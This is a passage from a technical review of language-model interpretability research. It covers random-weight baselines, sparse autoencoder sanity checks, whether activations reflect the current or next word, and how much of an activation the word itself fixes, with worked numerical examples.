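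So the presence of clusters in a transformer is not evidence of learning, and training may even push tokens apart. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison used cosines without first subtracting the mean activation, and a large shared component could explain the high values. The comparison also did not establish what the clusters contained, so those in the random model may not have been lexical.

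### Randomising the autoencoder instead

An SAE has its own weights, which can produce interpretable features even if the SAE's directions are partly arbitrary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) therefore randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model trained.

They first made artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations quite well using the wrong directions.

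On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, they compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had restricted weights. In their headline figures, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 when a probe was used to detect a concept from single features. On a test of editing facts by changing features, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 against 0.72.

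The restricted SAEs were less random than these figures suggest. The best of them had to keep each direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Training could still produce a direction equal to 0.8 times the starting vector plus 0.6 times any perpendicular vector. That leaves plenty of room to learn in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where unrelated directions usually have a cosine near 0. SAEs with frozen directions did worse, scoring about 0.57–0.62 on the editing test and accounting for 58% of the variance in one comparison where the ordinary SAE reached 85%. The result is still evidence against treating a high interpretability score as proof that an SAE has found the model's own features, but it doesn't show that learned directions are no better than random ones.

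### What a random baseline rules out

If a random network produces the same clusters as a trained one, the clusters alone are not evidence that training created them. They could still be useful to the trained network, which could rely on a grouping that comes from its architecture, as the predictors built on untrained recurrent networks did.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a left-to-right transformer with random weights almost certainly gives different final vectors to any two different texts. The vectors depend smoothly on the weights, so two texts have the same final vector either for all possible weights or for a vanishingly small share of them. Some choice of weights always separates the texts, which rules out the first option. Training preserves this property. In principle, then, a random network retains every lexical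 feature of its input, including spelling, length and frequency. But the theorem doesn't determine which vectors are close together, so it doesn't predict any particular clusters.

This explains how a probe can succeed on a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which a dead fish appeared to respond to photographs of people. It reports a similar result for BERT, an earlier transformer, with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews as input. A simple probe given the average of a sentence's activations could predict better than chance whether the sentence was positive. The network had learned nothing about opinions, but the average still reflected which words were present, and a word such as "awful" is a good clue that a sentence is negative.

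Different baselines therefore isolate different causes:

| What is random | What is still there | What follows if the cluster survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the model's weights | The text and the architecture | The cluster needs no training |
| The layers, but not the embeddings | Learned similarities between words | The layers did not have to learn it |
| The input vector of every token | The trained layers and word positions | It does not depend on which words appear |
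| Part of the SAE | The trained model | It does not need a fully trained SAE |

The scale of the random weights also matters. Large recurrent weights can break the contraction, and in Heap and colleagues' tests, random models with weights on the trained model's scale resembled the trained model more closely than models at initialization did. A single random network is therefore a weak baseline if a different scale would have changed the result.

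*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a "low bar". If a trained model produces clusters that random ones don't, the comparison shows that training made a difference, but not what the words in each cluster have in common. In the trained Pythia models, for instance, the features that spread over more tokens in deeper layers might group words with similar meanings, contexts or continuations.

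## Do activations group by the word just read or by the word to come?

"She wants to" and "She went to" end in the same word, but the first normally continues with a verb and the second with a place. "She can" ends in a different word but also normally continues with a verb. If activations group mainly by the input word, the activations at the two uses of "to" should be close. If they group mainly by the predicted word, the activation at "to" in "She wants to" should instead be close to the activation at "can". Next-word training favours grouping by prediction, at least in the last layer.

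### Contexts that can share an activation

Suppose that "She wants to" and "She can" have the same probabilities for the next word. During training, the penalty at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. For a given unembedding matrix, the average penalty for a context depends only on its final activation and on how often each word follows it. Those frequencies are the same for both contexts, so the best activation for one is also the best for the other, and the model cannot improve on the lowest average penalty at these two positions by keeping their activations apart.

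Imagine a simplified model with a three-word vocabulary, two-dimensional activations and no normalisation, where the rows of the unembedding matrix are (1, 0) for "go", (0, 1) for "eat" and (0, 0) for "sleep". The activation (2, 1) gives scores of 2, 1 and 0, which softmax converts into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. No other activation gives these probabilities. If the model's predictions are exactly right, any two contexts with these next-word probabilities must therefore produce the same final activation, whatever words they contain.

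In a real model, the activations will only be close, not identical. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that exact coincidences do not occur for almost all weights, and they found none in billions of comparisons across six language models.

The loss constrains the distances between contexts with different odds much less. If we add the activations (2, 4) and (3, 1) to the example, the nearest neighbour of (2, 1) is (3, 1), at a distance of 1, while (2, 4) is 3 away. If we then multiply the first coordinate of every activation by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every unembedding row by 10, all the scores stay the same, but the nearest neighbour changes. The activation (2, 1) becomes (20, 1), which is 10 away from (30, 1) and only 3 away from (20, 4). Wang (2026) points out in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* that any invertible linear map of the activations leaves the loss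 unchanged if we change the unembedding rows to compensate.

*All or None* (2024) finds that if two models make identical predictions and their vectors vary in every available direction, those vectors can differ only by an invertible linear map. But *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models with nearly identical predictions but very different activations. K-means and nearest neighbours both depend on distances, which an invertible linear map can change, so their results partly reflect which of many equally good coordinate systems training happened to reach.

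### When no context comes up twice

The argument so far assumes that a model can learn from its training data how likely each next word is in a given context. Short contexts recur with different next words, but most long ones occur only once, with a single next word. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, ask how a model could learn from such data that two contexts are alike. The theory of neural collapse, which describes classifiers trained until their error is almost zero, predicts that the model will not learn this. Under the theory, all inputs with the same label end up at one point, and the points for different labels are equally far apart, so an image classifier would place cars as far from trucks as from dogs.

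Each input in the paper's simplest toy language has three tokens: an identification number that occurs only once, a colour word and a shape word. For the input "768, dark red, small circle", the correct output is the single label "red circle". The two colours and four shapes make eight labels, and each colour and shape has three different words. There are 800 inputs, 100 for each label. "Red circle" and "red square" are separate labels, so inputs with these two labels share no continuation.

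Zhao and colleagues computed the inner product of the last-layer activations for every pair of inputs. They then correlated these values with two ideal tables of similarity:

| Pair of inputs | By shared attributes | By output label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two red circles | 2 | 1 |
| A red circle and a red square | 1 | 0 |
| A red circle and a blue star | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues trained transformers with one to eight layers and 4 to 64 dimensions for 10,000 passes through the data. In the largest model, the activations followed the table of shared attributes by pass 30. For some models the correlation with this table came close to 1. This correlation later fell, while the correlation with the label table kept rising. These changes were largest in the largest models, so the early grouping was not due to a lack of space. The grouping also appeared when they left out all pairs with the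 same label.

They explain the early grouping with a simpler model that adds up one vector for each input token and scales the sum to length 1. The tokens here are words such as "red" and "circle", plus the identification number. Changing the vector for "red" to improve the prediction of "red circle" also moves every other input that contains "red". Under certain assumptions about the starting weights, their theorem gives the first training step almost exactly. With 100 inputs per label, a red circle moves 201 parts toward its own label, 100 parts toward each of the four labels that share its colour or shape, and none toward the other three.

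The identification numbers eventually undo this. Each number belongs to one input, so the model can use it to move that input independently of the rest. A second theorem shows that if training reaches the best possible solution, all inputs with the same label coincide and any two labels have a cosine of −1/7.

In the simpler model, the early geometry is lexical because inputs are close when they contain the same words. The transformers had a harder task, because "dark red" and "light red" start as unrelated tokens and share only the labels they lead to. So even the early grouping by colour must have come partly from prediction.

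The other two toy languages are more like English. In the first, the class of a sentence's object depends on the classes of its subject and verb. There are ten subject classes and ten verb classes, and some classes are much more common than others. The order of events was the same, although some similarity between labels remained at the end. In the second language, the last word must match the class of an earlier word, and a bracketed tree determines which one. Position alone doesn't identify that word, but by pass 200 the activations had grouped by its class. Faint groups were still visible after 10,000 passes, and they were strongest in models with few dimensions.

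It is unclear which stage describes a large language model. Such models usually see most of their training text once rather than thousands of times, so they might never reach the later stage. But they predict a word at every position, including after short contexts that recur. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge both differences and leave their effects to future work.

### Same odds, different futures

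In a transformer, the activation at one position also affects predictions at later positions through attention, so it can be useful to keep information that doesn't help predict the next word. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied this with hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states at random and emit a symbol at each step.

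One of their examples cycles through three states, emitting a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. Someone who knows this rule but joins partway through has to work out the current state from the symbols. If they see "10", the 1 could be the fixed one followed by a random 0, or the random bit followed by the fixed 0. These are equally likely, so the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. If they see "01", it can only be the fixed pair, so the next symbol is a random bit.

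| Symbols seen | Belief that the fixed 0, fixed 1 or random bit is next | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance that the one after it is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | ½ | 0 |
| 10 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ | ¾ |
| 010 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

After "01" and after "10", the odds for the next symbol are even, but the two beliefs, treated as points in space, are 1.22 apart. A model that merged these histories would predict the next symbol just as well but would predict badly one step later. "010" and "011" end in different symbols but lead to the same belief, so a perfect predictor doesn't need to distinguish them. Grouping by belief therefore differs from grouping by either the last symbol or the odds for the next one.

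Shai and colleagues trained transformers on more complicated processes. One, called Mess3, has three states and three symbols, and its possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. Linear regression from the 64-dimensional final activations to the beliefs reproduced this fractal, which became clearer during training. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so it could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary data. But in Mess3 the odds for the next symbol have much the same geometry as the beliefs, so this result doesn't show which of the two the activations represent.

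Their other process does. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. There are 36 possible beliefs about its state, and many give the same odds for the next symbol. Distances between the beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the model's representations of them, compared with 31% for distances between the next-symbol odds.

This geometry was missing from the final layer. Shai and colleagues had expected that it might be, because only the unembedding uses the final activation, so distinctions that don't affect the next symbol can disappear there. But it was also missing from each of the other layers, and appeared only when they joined the activations of all layers into one vector.

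Regression looks for directions that match the beliefs, so these results show that the activations contain the beliefs, not that beliefs determine most of the distances. K-means on the same activations might have found different groups. Good prediction doesn't require this geometry. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

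A follow-up, *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), looked at the activations as a whole. It ran five processes in parallel and gave each combination of their outputs its own symbol, 432 in all. Tracking a separate belief about each process takes 10 dimensions in total, while tracking a joint belief about all five takes 242. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations of a model with 120 dimensions. Models with 480 dimensions gave similar results, so the model's size did not force the number to be small. This is stronger evidence that prediction can shape the whole space, but each belief in these processes corresponds to exactly one set of next-symbol odds, so the experiment can't show whether the beliefs or the odds shape it.

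The stage of training mattered here too. Even when dependencies between the processes made separate beliefs inaccurate, the models learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions later.

### What happens to the word across the layers

*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) compared three training tasks using the same text, architecture and starting weights. One six-layer transformer predicted the next word, another filled in words that had been masked or replaced, and a third encoded sentences for translation.

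They collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and used k-means to divide their activations into 10,000 clusters at each layer. They then estimated how much an activation's cluster reveals about its input word:

| Task | Information about the input word, from the bottom layer to the top |
| --- | --- |
| Next word | Falls steadily |
| Masked words | Falls, then recovers in the top two layers |
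| Translation | Falls, but much less |

A nearest-neighbour check gave the same result. For each sampled word, they combined 1,000 of its occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of the ten words with the most similar embeddings, then counted how many neighbours were the same word. In the next-word model, for example, "is", "are", "was" and "were" became mixed in the higher layers. Information about the previous word also decreased there, while information about the next word increased.

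Voita and colleagues attribute these differences to what each model's top layers have to provide. The masked-word model has to output the word at the current position, so it rebuilds that word from a more general representation. The translation model passes its activations to a second network, which needs information about what the words were. The next-word model can discard the current word once it has used it. The same reasoning would explain an earlier finding that untrained recurrent networks preserved word identity better than trained ones, since no training objective had led them to discard it.

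Later work on larger models confirms the shift from the current word to the next one. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) examined Gemma-2-2B, which uses the same table of vectors for its input and its output, so the researchers could look up which words best matched an activation at any layer. Up to about layer 6, the best match was usually the input word. In the middle layers it was often meaningless, and towards the end it was the next word or something similar. Over 1,000 Wikipedia passages, the switch came around layer 17 of 26. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B also switched, at somewhat different depths.

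The switch happened at different layers for different words. In one passage about the Fourier transform, the layer-20 activation at "musical" still matched "musical", while the one at "chord" already matched the next word, "into". So within a single layer, some activations can mostly reflect the input while others mostly reflect the prediction.

The evidence for a steady decline is weaker. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recover the input token at each layer of several Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The probes did best in the early layers and worst around the middle, then partly recovered before getting worse again near the output. Both results could be true, because a probe can succeed using a few directions that hardly affect which activations are neighbours. But the probe results show that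 a word's identity can become easier to recover again after the middle layers, even in a model that has to predict the next word.

Information about a word can also build up with depth. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) split ordinary words into two to five pieces and looked at the activation of the last piece. From layer 8 onwards, this activation often matched the output vector of the whole word. The match rate peaked at layer 15, at more than 80% of words. The embedding of the last piece does not contain the whole word, so the layers must have computed the word's identity from context.

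Information about the next word is available long before the late switch. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* trained a separate linear correction for each layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, then applied each model's own unembedding. At layer 1, this recovered the model's eventual prediction at about 20% of positions, from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. Without the correction, the unembedding recovered almost none of these predictions until the last fifth or so of the layers. The early layers thus contain predictive information in directions that the output does not yet use.

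Some of that 20% probably comes from the current word alone, because the correction can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Decoding the next word from an early activation is therefore not evidence against a lexical account of its geometry.

### Why a cluster of nouns fits both accounts

We would expect nouns to cluster whether activations grouped by the word just read or by the word to come, because nouns tend to come before the same words, such as "of", "and" and "is". Elman's tree has the same problem, since "man" and "woman" are both human nouns and his templates allow the same verbs after them.

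Looking only at the embeddings, before context enters, doesn't solve the problem. A model uses a vector for each possible next word to score it. Wang's main theorem relates the distance between two of these vectors to the difference between the contexts in which their words occur. If the model predicts perfectly and its activations vary enough, two words that occur in exactly the same contexts must have the same vector. In a simulation with 16 groups of words, the distances between groups had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts, although the model was never given the groups.

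In a model like Gemma-2-2B, the same vectors also serve as the input embeddings. "October" and "March" may then start close together because similar texts come before them, so even a cluster that depends only on the input word can come from prediction. The theorem is less useful for rare words, because its error term is the square root of the prediction error divided by the frequency of the rarer word. Once this term reaches 1, the bounds no longer constrain anything. For a word that makes up one in 100,000 tokens, the average prediction error would have to be below 0.00001 to avoid this.

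Examples where the two accounts disagree are more informative than a noun cluster. In a next-word model, the evidence from Voita and Lys suggests that the "to" of "She wants to" will be near the "to" of "She went to" in the early layers and may move closer to "can" towards the output. In a masked-word model, the two occurrences of "to" should move back together in the top layers, because the word to predict is "to" itself. Comparing these three activations at several layers and points in training would test this directly. Looking for clusters that match word classes might miss the effect, because "to" and "can" might never share a cluster that anyone would label as a word class.

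## How much of an activation is fixed by the word itself?

Estimates of how much of a deep-layer activation the input word still determines range from less than 5% to about 90%. They differ mainly because they are percentages of different things.

### The same word in different sentences

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) ran sentences that share words, such as two sentences about dogs, through BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent model, and computed the average cosine between each word's activations in different sentences. Because all activations in a layer share a large component, Ethayarajh then subtracted the average cosine between the activations of randomly chosen words. In GPT-2 this baseline was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

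In all three models, occurrences of a word were closer to one another than to other words, but the margin shrank with depth and had almost disappeared in GPT-2's last layer. The baseline may exaggerate the GPT-2 result, since a cosine can't exceed 1. If two random words already have a cosine of 0.99, the margin can be at most 0.01, however tightly each word's occurrences cluster. But same-word neighbour counts, which have no such limit, also fall towards the output.

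Ethayarajh also concluded that a fixed vector could explain less than 5% of the variance in a word's activations. This percentage is not an estimate of how much of an activation the word determines. It comes from a principal component analysis (PCA) of one word at a time, and is the share of variance along the first component minus the same share for random words. PCA normally begins by subtracting the mean, which is what a word's occurrences have in common. Suppose the occurrences of "dog" formed a tight round ball far from every other word. No direction within the ball would stand out, so in 768 dimensions the first component could account for well under 1% of the variance. Yet knowing that the word was "dog" would be enough to locate the activation almost exactly.

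### Separating word from class

*Everyone Was Right* estimates the word's share more directly, using words that can belong to either of two classes. "Walk", for example, can be a noun or a verb. The study averages the activations of "walk" over its uses as a noun, and separately over its uses as a verb. It then splits each average into four parts:

M[i,c] = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i,c)

Here M[i,c] is the average for word i in class c, and μ is the mean of all these averages. Take "walk" as a verb. The word component α(i) is the mean for "walk" across both classes, minus μ. The class component β(c) is the mean for all verbs, minus μ. The interaction γ(i,c) is whatever remains, which is specific to "walk" as a verb.

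A made-up example with two words and two dimensions shows how this works:

| | Noun | Verb | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| walk | (9, 7) | (7, 3) | (8, 5) |
| run | (1, 5) | (3, 5) | (2, 5) |
| Mean | (5, 6) | (5, 4) | (5, 5) |

The overall mean μ is (5, 5), so the word component of "walk" is (8, 5) − (5, 5) = (3, 0), and the class component of nouns is (5, 6) − (5, 5) = (0, 1). Adding these to μ gives (8, 6). The actual average for "walk" as a noun is (9, 7), so the interaction is the difference, (1, 1).

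Changing from verb to noun moves "walk" by (2, 4) but moves "run" by (−2, 0). With no interaction, the two words would move by the same amount.

In all four cells, the squared lengths of the components are 9 for the word, 1 for the class and 2 for the interaction. These sum to 12, so the word accounts for 75% of the variation among the averages, the class for 8% and the interaction for 17%.

Real averages also contain noise, because each covers a limited number of sentences. Squaring a noisy component makes it look too large, since squared errors can't cancel. *Everyone Was Right* therefore divides the occurrences into two halves, estimates each component separately in each half, and takes the dot product of the two estimates. For example, if an interaction is really (1, 1) and the halves give (1.5, 0.7) and (0.8, 1.4), the squared lengths are 2.74 and 2.60, both well above the true value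 of 2, but the dot product is 2.18. The errors in the two halves are independent, so their effect on the dot product averages out over many splits.

The researchers redrew the split 200 times. They also checked the method on artificial vectors with known components. When the interaction's true share was 20% and context varied fifty times as much as the averages did, the median estimate was 20.2%.

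### Two sets of shares

The study used six pretrained models. Three belong to the Pythia family, trained on about 300 billion tokens, and three are OPT-BabyLM models, trained on a corpus of only 100 million words. The text came from collections of English sentences with grammatical labels. To qualify, a word had to occur at least ten times in each of two classes. This left 78 words that were both nouns and verbs, and 49 nouns that were both subjects and objects. These are the shares at the deepest layer:

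| Component | Noun or verb: averages | Noun or verb: single tokens | Subject or object: averages | Subject or object: single tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word | 66–84% | 19–36% | 83–90% | 25–38% |
| Class | 5–10% | 2–3% | 4–8% | 1–3% |
| Interaction | 10–25% | 3–8% | 5–9% | 2–3% |
| Context | removed | 56–72% | removed | 58–71% |

The word accounts for between two thirds and nine tenths of the variation among averages, but only 19–38% of the variation among single tokens. Both shares are calculated from the same components but divided by different totals. In the largest Pythia model, for example, the word accounts for 18.8% of the variation among tokens in the noun–verb comparison, and the other two components account for 2.4% and 6.8%. The three components add up to 28%, so the word's share of the variation among averages is 18.8/28, or 67%.

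The same thing happens in the made-up example if individual occurrences scatter around their averages with a mean squared distance of 24. The total rises from 12 to 36, so the word's share drops from 75% to 25%, and context accounts for two thirds.

Averaging over contexts therefore makes a word look more important than it is in any single activation. If A, B and G are the sizes of the word, class and interaction components, S is the scatter due to context and n is the number of occurrences in each average, then

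word's share = A / (A + B + G + S/n)

In the example, this share is 25% for single tokens, 67% for averages of 16 occurrences, and 75% with the noise removed. Each of Elman's 29 centroids combined more than 900 occurrences on average, so his tree of centroids contained almost no scatter from context.

Within each model family, the share of a single token's activation that is fixed by the word falls as the models get larger. For nouns and verbs, it drops from 36% to 26% in the OPT-BabyLM models and from 22% to 19% in Pythia. All the models tested have fewer than 1.5 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far this trend continues in larger ones.

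These percentages also depend on which words were sampled. Each of the 78 can be a noun or a verb. Adding commas, numerals and "the" would probably spread the word averages further apart and raise the word's share. Like Adler and colleagues' centroids, the word component partly reflects the word's usual contexts.

### A fixed vector for every token

If the word determines a sizeable part of an activation, a table with one fixed vector per vocabulary item should help to reconstruct activations, even in deep layers. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) added such a table to a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so that the SAE only had to reconstruct what the table missed. They then replaced the language model's real activations with the reconstructed ones and measured how much its prediction error rose. In Pythia-1.4B, the error rose by 7.6% at layer 12 without the table and 4.5% with it. At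 layer 20 of 24, it rose by 15.5% without the table and 12.1% with it. The word is still useful at layer 20, although the table removes a smaller fraction of the added error than at layer 12.

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) attributes 79–91% of the variance in 13 of 14 models to "within-token context". It groups activations by the token that comes next in the text, so this share includes the effect of the current word and can't be compared directly with the word's share.

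The next token's identity and category account for the rest, which is 20%, 16% and 14% in the three Pythia models also studied in *Everyone Was Right*. That paper reports that the current word's shares for nouns and verbs were 22%, 20% and 19%. The two studies used different texts and different sets of words, so the small gap means little. The next-token shares also understate the role of prediction, because the text contains only one of the several words the model may have predicted.

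### Words that context changes more

Words differ too much for a single percentage to describe them all well. In Ethayarajh's results, words such as "the", "of" and "to" were among those that varied most across sentences, although they are not ambiguous the way "bank" is. Ethayarajh inferred that the variety of a word's contexts matters more than its number of meanings.

In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this with ten models of up to 32 billion parameters. They put each of 800 words into the same 128 sentence templates. For each word, they measured the average cosine between its 128 activations at each layer.

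To measure how much information a word carries by itself, the researchers inserted it into 150 questions, such as one about the gender of the person named. They recorded how far the model's answers differed from its average answers across all 800 words. Words that changed the answers more, such as the names of famous people, had more stable activations, while the activations of words that changed the answers less depended more on the sentence. For example, the model needs context to work out who "he" is, but "Newton" already identifies someone.

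The contexts were the same for every word, so variety of context cannot explain these differences. Ethayarajh's explanation may still be right for ordinary text, where "the" appears in more varied contexts than "Newton".

### An interaction that the data did not contain

The interaction in *Everyone Was Right* could reflect something special about how English treats "walk" as a verb. To test this, the study trained small networks on an artificial language with 60 words, 4 classes and 400 contexts. Each word occurred in each class in 24 different contexts. The word, class and context each contributed to the scores of 600 possible next tokens, and the researchers could include a word–class interaction or leave it out. The networks had one hidden layer of 8 to 256 units, either linear or with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

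When the language had no interaction, the linear networks couldn't form one, because a linear function of separate contributions is still a sum of separate contributions. The ReLU networks often formed an interaction anyway. In the widest ReLU networks, its median share was only 0.56%, but the method detected it in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

A single ReLU unit shows how this can happen. Suppose "walk" adds 1 to the unit's input and "run" subtracts 1, while the noun class adds 1 and the verb class subtracts 1.

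| | Input as noun | Input as verb | Output as noun | Output as verb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| walk | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| run | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Before the ReLU, changing from verb to noun adds 2 for both words. After it, the same change adds 2 for "walk" and nothing for "run". The ReLU has created an interaction between word and class that is as large as the word and class components.

Finding an interaction in a language model is therefore not enough to show that the language contains one. The pretrained models' interactions were much larger, at 5–25% of the variation among averages, but transformers also have many more nonlinear steps than these small networks. The same transformers with random weights would be a closer baseline.

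The study also tested whether the interaction was carried over from the preceding words. In a left-to-right model, the noun "walk" and the verb "walk" differ only in what came before them. The researchers fitted a linear map to predict each word's activation from the previous word's, excluding the study's words as targets, and then applied the map to those words. The map accounted for 8–21% of the interaction at the deepest layer, so most of the interaction must come from the model processing the word and its context together, rather than from context having the same effect on every word.

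### Finding the word with a probe

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, followed word identity through 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. At each layer they trained a linear probe to identify a word's lexeme, which is its dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"). Another probe identified its inflection, such as plural or past tense. For English, the accuracies were:

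| Property | First layer | Halfway | Last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexeme | 83–98% | 59–87% | 31–79% |
| Inflection | 90–94% | 94–98% | 91–97% |

The models appear to gradually lose information about a word's identity but keep information about its grammatical form. Part of this apparent loss may reflect the difficulty of the task, since there are far more lexemes than inflections and rare lexemes cause most of the errors.

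A high score on lexemes also doesn't show that the model groups "walk" with "walked", because the probe could have memorised which forms belong together. Li and Subramani tested this by giving each word form a random label and training the same probe to predict it. They call the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones "selectivity". It was mostly 40–60 percentage points for inflection after the first layer, and ranged from about 0 to 18 for lexemes. In the first layer of Llama 3 8B, the probe got 86% of lexemes and 87% of the random labels right.

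This undermines the lexeme result as evidence of a shared "walk" in the early layers, but not the evidence that the word form is present. "Walked" has the same random label in every sentence, so the probe can predict the label only by recognising the form. The control accuracy therefore measures how easily a linear probe can recover the word. In Llama 3 8B it fell to 63% at the last layer, so the word form becomes harder to recover.

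Training seems to contribute to this loss. In OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, lexeme accuracy was lower later in pretraining than earlier. This fits Voita and colleagues' account of next-word models.

### Why class is easy to decode

Class accounts for only a few per cent of the variation among tokens, but probes detect it easily. In one test, *Everyone Was Right* removed the class direction that all words share, then trained a probe to separate the noun and verb uses of the same word. The probe was right 90% of the time in the largest OPT-BabyLM model and 94% in the largest Pythia model. For subjects and objects, the figures were 80% and 84%, and guessing would have given 50% in both cases.

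A probe can do this because it needs only one direction in which the classes differ reliably, while the variance share counts variation in every direction. Imagine activations with 196 dimensions, in each of which context produces random scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5. In one of these dimensions, nouns are also centred on 1 and verbs on −1. Context contributes a variance of 196 × 0.25 = 49 and class contributes 1, so class accounts for 2% of the total. But a probe that uses only the sign of that coordinate would classify about 98% of tokens correctly.

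Two random nouns would typically be 9.9 apart, and a noun and a verb 10.1. This difference is so small that a method that relies on distances can miss a property that a probe detects almost every time.

Li and Subramani found an extreme case in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where a few dimensions reach values of around 8,000 and one or two principal components can account for most of the variance. Inflection accuracy was still 96% halfway through the model.

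A probe for grammatical class may also be detecting the word rather than its class. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) points out that many words nearly always belong to one class, so a probe that recognises the word can infer the class. The noun–verb probe above avoids this problem because it compares uses of the same word.

Shen and colleagues' more general solution is to run the probe in reverse. They predict the activations from word and grammar features, then leave out one kind of feature and measure how much more variance goes unexplained. This puts all features on the same scale, unlike probe accuracies. For example, ordinary probes on the speech model wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but we can't tell from these accuracies which property shapes the activations more. With the reversed probe, word features and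 grammatical features each explained variance that the other did not.

A small share of the variance can still matter for the output, because the unembedding amplifies some directions more than others. In the six models studied in *Everyone Was Right*, the noun–verb distinction accounted for 5–10% of the variation among averages in the last hidden layer and 12–15% after the unembedding.

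## Does a word's form outweigh its meaning?

The word was by far the largest component of the averages for words like "walk". But "walk" means much the same thing as a noun and as a verb, so that component could reflect either the word's form or its meaning. To separate the two, researchers need words with one form and several meanings, such as the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money, as well as different words that share a meaning.

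### Crossing form with meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, made this comparison with 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs in nine transformers of 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Their sentences came from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have marked the sense of each word. They chose two distant senses of each word, with at least five sentences per sense, and compared pairs of sentences in four conditions. The cosines in this example are made up:

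| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same word | "bank" (money) and "bank" (money): 0.6 | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river): 0.5 |
| Different word | "bank" (money) and "lender": 0.3 | "bank" (money) and "kick": 0.2 |

They compared neurons rather than whole activations. A neuron here is one of the numbers that an MLP computes between its two matrices, and GPT-2 has 3,072 of them per layer. A single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network has more features than neurons, so the features must share neurons. But a neuron that responds to both river banks and financial banks may simply be responding to the word "bank".

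Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the four conditions in a lexical contribution ratio:

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

In the example, R is (0.5 − 0.3)/(0.6 − 0.2) = 0.5. Sharing a word adds 0.3 to the cosine and sharing a meaning adds 0.1, so here an R of 0.5 means that the word adds three times as much as the meaning, not that it accounts for half of the overlap. If we call these contributions w and m, R equals (w − m)/(w + m). It is 1 if only the word matters, 0 if word and meaning matter equally, and negative if meaning matters more.

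In all nine models, average overlap was highest for the same word with the same meaning, followed by the same word with different meanings, synonyms, and unrelated words. R fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across GPT-2's layers, so the word's contribution dropped from about 6.5 times that of meaning to about 1.8 times. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, R averaged 0.45. In ELECTRA, which is trained to detect words that have replaced the original ones, R instead fell to 0.25 halfway through the network and rose to 0.54 in the last layer. This resembles the masked-word model of Voita and colleagues, which rebuilt the input word near the output because its task required it.

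The design somewhat favours form, because two uses of "bank" match exactly in form but synonyms match only roughly in meaning. A left-to-right model also can't use clues that come after the word, such as "lent him money" in "the bank lent him money". *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) dropped all the verbs from a similar test because the clue always came after the verb, as in "broke the promise". BERT, which can use clues on both sides, had an average ratio of 0.40 across layers, compared with 0.48 for GPT-2. GPT-2's inability to use later clues may explain part of that difference.

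### Is the effect inherited from the embeddings?

The neurons might overlap simply because both occurrences of "bank" start with the same embedding. To check this, Ait Hou and Hwa also calculated R from the embeddings alone. They argue that if R is higher in the MLPs than in the embeddings, the effect is not simply inherited from the input. Their tables give these values:

| Model | Embeddings | Layer 0 | Next layer listed | Lowest layer |
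| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
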